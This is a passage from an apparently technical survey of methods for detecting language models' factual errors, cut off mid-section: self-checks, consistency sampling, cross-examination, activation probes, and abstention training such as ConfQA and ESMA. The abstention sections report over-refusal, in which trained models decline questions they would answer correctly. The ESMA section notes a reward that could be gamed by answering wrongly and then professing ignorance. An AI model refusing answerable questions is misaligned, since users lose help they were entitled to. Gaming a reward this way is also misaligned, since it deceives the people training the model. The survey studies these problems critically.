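A check made after the model answers can use the answer as well as the question. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a check in which the model is given the question and its own answer and judges whether the answer is true. The suspicion score depends on the probability the model assigns to the word "True", so the check takes one extra call but works only where users can see token probabilities.

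A version without probabilities is to ask the model if it is sure. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on four sets of factual questions and counted "no" as a flag. Between 78% and 85% of the flagged answers were wrong, but the check caught only 18% to 36% of the wrong answers.

Letting the model reason first helps a lot. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) gave models single sentences and asked whether each contained misinformation. They asked for a direct yes or no in one prompt. In the other, they told the model to think step by step, which led it to break the sentence into parts and check each against what it could recall. Both prompts included ten worked examples and took one call per sentence.

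| Model | Direct: precision | Direct: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.1% | 21.9% | 83.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.8% | 23.3% | 84.9% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.8% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 68.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 58.2% of what Kadotani and colleagues call its own hallucinations. The term is generous, because the models wrote the false sentences on request, by changing one word in a sentence they had been told was true. For example, a model described the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey as Irish, a mistake it might never have made by itself. To check for this, the researchers hid the changed word and had the model fill the gap. It chose the same false word only 3.17% of the time, though that was about four times the chance rate.

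Falsehoods written on request are probably easier to catch than real errors. Cohen and colleagues tested a more thorough check on both kinds. With ChatGPT, the check rejected 84% to 98% of the requested falsehoods, such as the claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica, but only 71% to 77% of the model's real errors. The 58.2% figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore probably optimistic. The precision figures are optimistic too, because half of the sentences were false.

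GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Recall was higher for subjects with more Wikipedia page views (a rank correlation of 0.57). This makes sense, since a model can only flag "Ireland" as wrong if it can produce "Scotland". The check is therefore weakest on obscure facts, where models make most of their errors.

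When a model changes its answer after being told it was wrong, the change is poor evidence of an error. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a "Second Chance Game" in which researchers told models that an earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was. As a control, they told the models instead that the answer had been lost in transmission. Some answers changed even then, because the prompt was different, and several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong. A useful check should therefore not suggest which reply is expected.

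### Looking for disagreement

The simplest detector repeats a question and compares the replies, relying on the model's guesses to vary between attempts. Rewording the question can also bring out that variation. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*. ChatGPT named Ravi Shankar Sharma when they asked who had written the lyrics of the Indian song "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja", but Pyarelal Santoshi when they asked who the lyricist was. The right answer is Vanshidhar Shukla.

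Their procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model reword the question ten times.
2. Have it check that each new version means the same as the original, and drop any that don't.
3. Have it answer every version at temperature 0, so that only the wording can change the answer.
4. Have it judge whether pairs of answers are the same or contradict each other.
5. Turn the judgements into a suspicion score.

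This takes about 40 calls per question. The score combines two measures. The first is the share of new answers that agree with the original one. The second is entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread:

entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

Suppose five of ten answers agree with the original. If the other five all name the same other person, the entropy is 0.69. If they name five different people, it is 1.50. Both patterns have 50% agreement, but the second looks much more like guessing. For models that reveal token probabilities, Zhao and colleagues also measured how unusual the wording of the question was. They used labelled questions to fit a formula that combines the measures, so this version needs some training data. A simple weighted sum worked about as well, though.

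They report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Flagging at random scores about the base rate, so a result means little unless compared with that rate. The table compares rewording the question with repeating it unchanged ten times. The rewording results leave out the measure of unusual wording. FaVIQ and ComQA are sets of factual questions.

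| Model and questions | Random flags | Same question repeated | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, FaVIQ | 46.0 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| ChatGPT, ComQA | 27.1 | 31.8 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4, FaVIQ | 37.7 | 51.3 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4, ComQA | 23.0 | 37.3 | 59.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, FaVIQ | 31.6 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, ComQA | 35.3 | 50.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, FaVIQ | 31.4 | 59.2 | 41.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, ComQA | 37.3 | 65.3 | 52.4 |

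Rewording the question did better than repeating it in six of the eight comparisons, but for Llama 2, repeating it worked much better. With only 200 test questions per set, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The best method depends on the model, which is a good reason to test the methods on that model's own errors.

The detector in *AutoHall*, by Cao and colleagues, has the model write more references for the same claim and looks for contradictions between them and the first. Because it compares whole paragraphs, it doesn't need a short answer. However, every prompt repeats the claim, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it is told could keep inventing articles that support a false claim, and the detector would find no contradictions. Real articles can also contradict each other, as they may have about the ages of the infected children in Nueces County.

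### Asking again about each detail

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, which tests details one by one to show which are wrong. Comparing whole paragraphs doesn't show this. For example, given the sentence "Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006", a tagging program picks out the names and dates, and a small language model writes a question for each. The target model answers these questions at temperature 0, and GPT-4.1-mini compares the new answers with the original sentence. The new answer gives the last date as 2022 instead of 2006, so the method flags the dates but not "Argentina" or "World Cup".

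Details that match go through a second test. The program checks the probabilities of the five most likely tokens in the new answer. If they are nearly equal, the model could easily have written something else, so the program flags the detail anyway. The final score is the share of flagged details. On Natural Questions, the whole procedure averaged 3.8 calls per answer and took Llama-3.1-8B 9.5 seconds. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares an answer with repeated samples, took 13.4 seconds with 20 samples.

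The two methods were about equally accurate for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, where ConFactCheck had a PR-AUC of 0.73 and the best version of SelfCheckGPT had 0.76. On WebQA, another set of factual questions, ConFactCheck did better, with 0.66 against 0.54. Gupta and colleagues don't report precision and recall at a fixed threshold.

These scores look higher than those of Zhao and colleagues mainly because the models were wrong more often. Gupta and colleagues give the error rates for three Phi-3 models from Microsoft. The smallest got 65% of Natural Questions wrong, so random flags would score about 0.65, and ConFactCheck scored 0.69. For the largest, random flags would score about 0.54, and ConFactCheck scored 0.71. ConFactCheck therefore improved on chance modestly for the largest model and barely at all for the smallest.

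Replacing the names and dates with randomly chosen words barely changed the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 0.73 to 0.72 on Natural Questions and rose from 0.66 to 0.68 on WebQA. The method's success therefore seems to depend much less on choosing the important details than on asking the model again.

Checking every detail can also flag an answer that is basically right. When asked for the modern name of the State, War, and Navy Building in Washington, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952. It was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the reply because of the date, but this counted as a false alarm in the test because the name was right. A user would probably want the flag, but a dataset builder who asks for one fact at a time should check only that fact.

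### Cross-examining the answer

The methods so far decide on their questions in advance. In *LM vs LM*, a second model, or the same model with a different prompt, plays the part of a lawyer questioning a witness. Cohen and colleagues call the two roles examiner and examinee:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions that would help to test it.
2. The examinee answers them.
3. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
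4. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it reaches no clear decision, which happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the claim counts as wrong.

In one example, the examinee's claim is that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. The examiner generates questions about whether emperors commonly wore beards and whether any records or paintings show Augustus with one. The examinee's answer to both is no, which contradicts the claim.

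An examination averaged six or seven questions, or roughly a dozen calls including the examiner's own turns. The table shows precision and then recall for ChatGPT examining itself on 1,000 questions from each set. LAMA and PopQA consist of simple facts from knowledge collections. In the first row, ChatGPT only had an instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure, which adds no calls. For the last row, the researchers ran three examinations of each claim and flagged the claims rejected in at least two.

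| Check | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" | 49.1% / 52.4% | 48.7% / 66.5% | 62.5% / 60.7% | 70.0% / 61.1% |
| One examination | 85.1% / 70.7% | 82.8% / 71.6% | 74.5% / 74.9% | 83.6% / 77.1% |
| Two of three examinations | 86.6% / 75.8% | 84.5% / 80.8% | 82.3% / 76.1% | 87.0% / 84.0% |

Cohen and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the method catches more than 70% of false claims with more than 80% precision. That is accurate for the version with three examinations, but a single examination often did worse, especially with GPT-3. The results on LAMA are the most impressive, because ChatGPT got only 19% of those questions wrong. The check still reached 85% precision there, so it can have flagged only about 3% of the right answers.

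The labels are also better than in many studies, because people reread every claim that string matching had marked wrong. But all three models (ChatGPT, GPT-3 and the first LLaMA) are from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make fewer of the errors that a few simple questions would expose, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to them.

Further questions can't expose a mistake if the model gives matching wrong answers to all of them. In a set of 96 transcripts, the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with only about 14% of the cases where the original claim was right. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six, and repeated the wrong number when asked.

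### Requiring several checks to agree

Combining checks can raise precision, but the gain depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. A check that flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones produces 140 correct flags and 40 false alarms, so its precision is 140 out of 180, or 78%.

Suppose we add a second check with the same rates and flag an answer only if both checks do. If their mistakes are independent, both checks flag 49% of the wrong answers (0.7 × 0.7) and 0.25% of the right ones (0.05 × 0.05). That leaves 98 correct flags and 2 false alarms. Precision rises to 98%, but recall falls to 49%.

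| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 140 | 40 | 78% | 70% |
| Both of two, independent | 98 | 2 | 98% | 49% |
| Both of two, partly correlated | 119 | 21 | 85% | 60% |
| Either of two, independent | 182 | 78 | 70% | 91% |
| Two of three, independent | 157 | 6 | 96% | 78% |

In the correlated row, the second check repeats the first check's verdict half the time and gives an independent verdict the other half. Precision rises only to 85%, because most of the remaining false alarms are ones the second check repeated. If it always repeated the first check's verdict, adding it would use more compute without changing the results.

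Flagging an answer when at least two of three examinations reject it looks like the best rule, because it improves both precision and recall. Cohen and colleagues used this rule, so we can test how independent their examinations were. On LAMA, three independent examinations with the error rates of a single one should have reached about 99% precision and 79% recall, but the actual figures were 86.6% and 75.8%. Nearly all the expected gain in precision was missing, so the three examinations must have rejected many of the same right answers.

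This isn't surprising, because all three used the same model and prompts and differed only in their follow-up questions. Checks of different types should overlap less. Zhao and colleagues found that adding token probabilities and repeated answers to their own measures kept improving results for Vicuna and Llama 2. But any two checks that rely on the same model's memory will share whatever falsehoods it has learned.

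Which rule to use depends on what happens to the flagged answers. If a person will review them, "either of two" misses few errors but gives the reviewer more to read. If a program will replace every flagged answer with "I don't know", a stricter rule keeps more of the correct answers.

### Errors that do not change

Looking for disagreement only works if wrong answers vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error.

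They counted these errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. For example, if a model makes 120 errors that vary and 80 that don't, resampling can catch at most 60% of them. If a better model makes half as many errors that vary and still makes 80 that don't, the limit falls to 43%.

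Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs over the four models and both sets of questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
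| Probes on two models | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on self-consistent errors because of how they are defined. The researchers selected errors with no variation at all, while some right answers vary a little, so the right answers look more suspicious than the wrong ones. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative because the definition doesn't force them to do badly. Both beat chance on self-consistent errors, but by much less than on other errors.

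Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on the test. Like WACK's six answers, 15 samples at a low temperature can miss a right answer that the model would sometimes give. Tan and colleagues kept the wording of each question fixed, so some of these errors might have changed if the questions had been reworded, as in Zhao and colleagues' method. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses errors that stay the same.

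### Bringing in a second model

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have another model read the answer. They give the question and the target model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations. They combine its score with that of a probe on the target model:

score = (1 − λ) × score from target model + λ × score from verifier

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is chosen by trying different values on a separate set of labelled answers. Unlike the other checks here, this one needs training, and it needs access to the activations of both models.

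The rationale is that models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of this low overlap must come from size, though, since a model with five times as many parameters will know many of the answers.

Size also seems to explain much of the benefit. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the AUROC depended on the verifier as follows:

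| Verifier | Target model's probe alone | Verifier's probe alone | Both | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, which leaves out the target model. The larger verifiers help mostly because they have more knowledge than the target, so it might be easier to ask the larger model the question and compare its answer, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this. Llama-3.2-3B is less than half the size of the target and does slightly worse alone, yet adding it raises the score by 0.02. This suggests that a different model can help even when it doesn't have more knowledge, although the gain is small.

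A second model is no help if the model under test is the strongest available, or if both have learned the same popular misconception.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A self-consistent error could simply mean that the model has learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for cases where a model confidently gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. They began with WACK, the procedure that finds facts a model gets right in all of its attempts, and then altered the prompt, using either the story of Alice and Bob or a request in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. If the model now answered wrongly, they measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two likeliest first tokens, and semantic entropy.

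To decide what counts as certain, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

threshold = the value *t* that minimises (wrong answers with certainty above *t*) + (right answers with certainty below *t*)

They set the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is the more cautious choice. With the natural proportions, right answers would greatly outnumber wrong ones, and the threshold would drop, so more errors would count as certain.

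Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. A detector using this threshold would miss those errors but catch the rest, so certainty is still a useful signal. Extra training to follow instructions made it less useful. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral-7B model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% were above 0.9. Gemma-2-27B's errors had about the same certainty as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher.

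These confident errors seem to recur on certain facts even when the prompt changes. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that each model made confidently under the two altered prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the two sets of errors had a Jaccard similarity of 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors in the same numbers.

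Repeating the altered prompt would miss many of these errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer with high probability each time. Without the altered prompt, the same model repeatedly answered every one of these questions correctly. A detector could therefore ask only the factual question in a new conversation and treat the original answer as suspect if the new one differs. This would miss errors that the model makes under every prompt, which still require a different model or an outside source to detect.

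## Training detectors and abstention on the error dataset

Questioning a model again requires extra calls for every answer and misses many of the errors that the model repeats. With a labelled error dataset, researchers can instead train a probe on the model's activations to detect errors, which leaves the model unchanged, or retrain the model to decline questions like the ones it got wrong. Both approaches generally require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can usually apply them only to open models.

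### How a probe produces a flag

Each layer of a model produces a list of activations for every token. To build a probe, researchers choose a layer and a token, often the last token of the answer, and save the activations at that point for every answer in the dataset. A linear probe turns them into a score:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the activations resemble those of the wrong answers in the training set.

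Fitting the probe means adjusting *w* and *b* to make the average loss as small as possible:

loss = −[*y* ln(score) + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − score)]

The label *y* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A wrong answer that the probe scores at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the training loss, while one scored at 0.1 adds 2.30, so the probe's confident mistakes increase the loss most. A probe can have thousands of parameters, often more than there are training examples. It can therefore fit the training set by coincidence, so its results are meaningful only on questions left out of training.

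The detector flags an answer when its score exceeds a threshold. The threshold need not be 0.5. Researchers can choose it using a separate set of labelled answers, for example so that the detector flags 10% of the correct ones. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers.

The model computes its activations anyway, so running a linear probe costs almost nothing. The expensive part is the labelled data.

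### Real errors and invented errors

Many studies train detectors on a generic dataset, which pairs each question with its correct answer and an invented wrong one. Simhi and colleagues tested whether training on a model's own errors works better. For the generic set, they had Mistral invent plausible wrong answers, such as that Count Basie's main instrument was the trumpet (it was the piano). The target model then read each question with an answer attached. For the model-specific set, they used WACK, their procedure for separating errors a model makes because it lacks the knowledge from errors it makes despite having it. They kept only questions whose answers the target model knew, and used the wrong answers it gave when the prompt contained false examples.

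They trained a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, on each set and tested both on the target model's own answers. The generic detectors always did worse, even for Mistral, which had generated the invented answers.

The model-specific detectors could also use the activations at the last token of the question to predict an error before the model had written anything. The generic detectors were no better than chance at that point, because a generic dataset contains each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the activations are identical until the answer begins.

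This is good evidence against training on invented errors, but it doesn't show that every model needs its own dataset. The two training sets differed both in who wrote the answers and in whether the model knew the facts. And Simhi and colleagues tested only unused-knowledge errors, which were a minority of these models' errors.

Probes can also separate the two kinds of error, though not well. With equal numbers of right answers, unused-knowledge errors and missing-knowledge errors, guessing would be right 33% of the time. The classifiers were right 60% to 70% of the time when false examples in the prompt caused the unused-knowledge errors, and about 50% with milder prompts. A detector trained on errors from the prompt with false examples lost about five percentage points of accuracy when tested on the story of Alice and Bob, so what it learned was not specific to one prompt.

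### Predicting errors before the answer

If a warning comes before the answer, the system can search the web or pass the question to a stronger model without first generating a wrong answer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) changes two things about the probes that give such warnings.

The first change is to the label. A model may answer a question correctly at temperature 0 and still get it wrong in most random samples. A single label hides this, so they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and used the share of wrong ones as the training target:

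soft target = wrong answers / 10

A question answered wrongly in four of ten samples gets 0.4 instead of 0 or 1. If the samples are independent and the grading is correct, this fraction provably has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the model's error rate on that question. The estimate is still rough with ten samples, since the standard error is about 0.15 at a true rate of 0.4.

The other change is to the input. Instead of averaging the activations of all the tokens in the prompt, the probe learns which tokens matter:

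*h* = Σ α_j *h*_j, where α_j = exp(*q* · *h*_j) / Σ exp(*q* · *h*_k)

The list *q* is learned along with the other weights, and a token whose activations match it counts for more in the sum. The table gives the AUROC on Natural Questions. In the second column, the model reported its own confidence without answering.

| Model | Self-report | Average of tokens | Learned weights | Learned weights, soft targets |
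|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Learned weights added 0.09 on average, and soft targets added another 0.02. The same type of probe averaged 0.73 whether it was given only the question or the answer as well, so waiting for the answer gained almost nothing here. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts in sequence, probes that were also given the answer did better for most of the models.

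Miftakhova and Zaytsev report that soft targets helped on all three question sets. But on HotpotQA, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B each have the same results to two decimal places with and without soft targets, which is odd for probes trained on different labels. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also describe two of the sets as extractive, meaning each answer is a phrase in a supplied text, so some of the results may not carry over to closed-book questions. Soft targets only make sense if the deployed model samples its answers at random, and if it always runs at temperature 0, the single label is the right target.

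### Finding the wrong detail in a long answer

If a biography contains thirty facts and two are wrong, a single score for the whole text doesn't show which two. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) score each claim separately. Their "uncertainty head" is a small neural network attached to a frozen language model, so it doesn't change the model's answers.

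The detector head uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. For every token, it takes the weights on the previous two to five tokens from every attention head in every layer, along with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Adding the layers' ordinary activations lowered its PR-AUC on biographies from 0.64 to 0.59. Shelmanov and colleagues think those activations contain so much information about the subject matter that a detector learns the topic instead of the signs of an error.

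To produce training data, the target model wrote biographies of fairly well-known people. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, reasoned about each claim, and then labelled it supported, unsupported or unknown. Labelling one model's answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100, so repeating the labelling for a new model is affordable.

On biographies by Mistral-7B, the head had a PR-AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.29 for random flags and 0.50 for the best method without training. The head also beat both on subjects it had not been trained on. It scored 0.47 on films, compared with 0.10 and 0.27, and 0.34 on landmarks, compared with 0.12 and 0.20. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and test answers. If it makes the same mistake in both sets, a head that has learned the mistake is scored as correct for repeating it.

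In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token as the model writes it. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the names, dates and citations in each answer and searched the web for evidence. The probe is the linear one described above, but it is trained to give a high score to at least one token in a false detail and a low score to every token in a true one. One high score is enough because only some of the tokens in a false detail may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's own layers.

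The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. Recall is the share of false details the detector flags at a threshold where it also flags 10% of the true ones. LongFact contains prompts for long factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Detector | LongFact: AUROC | LongFact: recall | HealthBench: AUROC | HealthBench: recall | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: recall |
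|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes performed much better than semantic entropy. Still, if 20 of 100 details in an answer are false, even the best probe on LongFact would flag about 14 of the false details and 8 true ones.

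The adapters change the model's answers unless the training penalises such changes. With a suitable penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's answers stayed almost the same, and the probe's AUROC on LongFact was still 0.89.

The labels are noisier than these scores suggest. Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labelling process caught 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as false. At those rates, if a fifth of the details were false, 44% of the "false" labels would be wrong. The process also labels a detail false when Claude finds too little evidence for it, so obscure but true facts are counted as errors.

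Short closed-book questions are much easier to label, and a dataset of them is a good basis for checking short answers but a weaker one for checking essays. A probe trained on TriviaQA was about 0.10 worse on long answers than one trained on long answers. A probe trained on long answers was less than 0.05 worse on short answers than one trained on short answers.

### Borrowing another model's errors

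Obeso and colleagues also trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B's activations, using text that Llama-3.1-8B had written. The probe's AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. Probes built for one model and tested on another model's text usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text.

This seems to conflict with the WACK results because the two studies compared different things. WACK's generic set used invented errors rather than real ones like Llama's. Models also lack many of the same facts, but unused-knowledge errors differ a great deal between models. Another model's real errors are probably a good substitute for a model's own when training a general detector. Neither study tested whether they help detect unused-knowledge errors, and measuring a detector's precision on a particular model still requires that model's own answers.

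### Wrong answers that look like knowledge

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. They call an error an unassociated hallucination when the model has learned nothing about the subject. For example, it might guess that a woman called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. An associated hallucination relies on a strong link the model has learned. If it answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a link between Obama and Chicago that also helps it answer other questions about him correctly.

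To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, they blocked the attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if blocking changed the probabilities more than it did on average for right answers. Llama-3-8B answered 12,293 questions made from Wikidata facts and got 3,506 right. Of its errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 unassociated.

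They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from right answers, with equal numbers of both. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama-3-8B, unassociated | Llama-3-8B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
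| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

In the last row, page views separate unassociated errors from right answers nearly as well as a probe does, even though they contain no information about the model. A detector can therefore look successful mainly by recognising obscure subjects, so anyone who builds one should compare it with page views.

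The definition of associated errors accounts for part of the gap. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much they depended on the subject, so the associated errors, which depended on it most, were bound to resemble right answers in that respect. They acknowledge this for the attention results. The activations at the subject's name are more independent evidence of the resemblance, because the sorting did not use them directly. Still, the best probe on associated errors was clearly above chance. It read only the last layer, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev often found a stronger signal in the middle layers.

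Probes are therefore likely to miss wrong facts about familiar subjects, where the model has strong but misleading associations. A falsehood that the model learned from its training text should be equally hard to detect, since the model recalls it in the same way as a true fact. However, Tan and colleagues' probes did fairly well on errors that the model repeated every time, so many of those errors are probably still guesses about unfamiliar subjects.

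Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors in this test. Among the most-viewed subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of the errors. People ask about famous subjects more often, so the share in ordinary use is probably closer to 30% than to 16%.

### Teaching a model to decline

The same labels can train the model to abstain. Meta used such labels to teach Llama 3 to refuse questions about its pretraining data that it had consistently answered incorrectly. The main risk is over-refusal, where the model declines questions it would have answered correctly.

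R-Tuning, from 2023, is an early version of this method. Each training example contains a question, an answer, and a follow-up question about whether the model is sure. The target reply is "I am sure" if the model originally answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it did not. A program later removes any answer the model marks as unsure. A related method, IDK, trains the model to answer a question only if its earlier answers were correct and consistent over several attempts.

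*ConfQA* (2025), from Meta, uses simpler labels. Llama-3.1-70B answered questions about single facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, with popular and obscure subjects equally represented. The larger Llama-3.1-405B graded the answers. The training label was the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure about the answer" if it had been wrong. Three thousand examples were enough to train the model. The training prompt contained the instruction "Answer only if you are confident", which users can include or leave out when they prompt the trained model.

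The table shows results on SimpleQA and on CRAG, which includes some questions that require reasoning. Meta's researchers trained the R-Tuning and IDK versions themselves, also on DBpedia.

| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.0% | 35.9% | 58.7% | 25.7% |
| R-Tuning | 3.7% | 13.0% | 31.6% | 13.4% |
| IDK | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20.7% | 1.1% |
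| ConfQA, plain question | 17.3% | 26.8% | 57.0% | 23.4% |
| ConfQA, with the instruction | 4.9% | 2.1% | 39.4% | 4.4% |

*ConfQA* claims error rates below 5%, and these results support that except on DBpedia, where the rate was 5.2%. But with the instruction, the model lost a third of its right answers on CRAG, 39% on DBpedia and three quarters on SimpleQA.

On CRAG, the untrained model gave 2.3 right answers for every wrong one, so abstaining at random would lose 2.3 right answers for each error avoided. ConfQA with the instruction lost 0.9, IDK 1.5 and R-Tuning 2.2, so ConfQA was much more selective than chance and R-Tuning only slightly more. On SimpleQA, ConfQA answered only 7% of the questions, but 70% of those answers were right, compared with 36% before training. Only 22% of R-Tuning's answers were right, a lower share than the untrained model's. *ConfQA* suggests that R-Tuning does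 worse because its training data also contain correct answers that the model did not know.

An experiment with different labels supports this explanation. When Meta's researchers replaced "I am unsure" with the correct answer, the trained model answered nearly everything, and its errors on SimpleQA rose from 35% to 68%. Training a model on facts it lacks seems to teach it to answer whether or not it has the information, so the right label for a question depends on the model being trained.

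Over-refusal matters less if a refusal leads to a search. In another test, the system searched the web only when ConfQA refused to answer or the question was about something that changes over time. It answered 62.3% of CRAG questions correctly, compared with 61.1% when it searched every time, and its median response time was 1.3 seconds instead of 1.9.

Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had been getting right, so it did not distinguish associated errors from right answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the questions with those errors.

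### Matching "do you know?" to the answers

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, train a model to predict its own success. Their method is called ESMA, short for Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment. Each TriviaQA question appears in two separate conversations. In one, the model answers it. In the other, the model says whether it knows the answer. The reward depends on both replies:

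| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the reward depended only on whether the two replies matched, a model could earn the maximum by answering every question wrongly and saying it didn't know. Under the reward used here, a wrong answer never earns more than a right one.

Ordinary training methods have difficulty with a reward that spans two conversations, so ESMA uses trial and error. It makes many copies of the model, adds a little random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy. It then moves the original model towards the copies that did well:

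new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised reward × noise)

The number α sets the size of the step, and the process repeats for many generations.

To avoid giving credit to a model that always says "yes", Park and colleagues use a measure called *d′* (d-prime):

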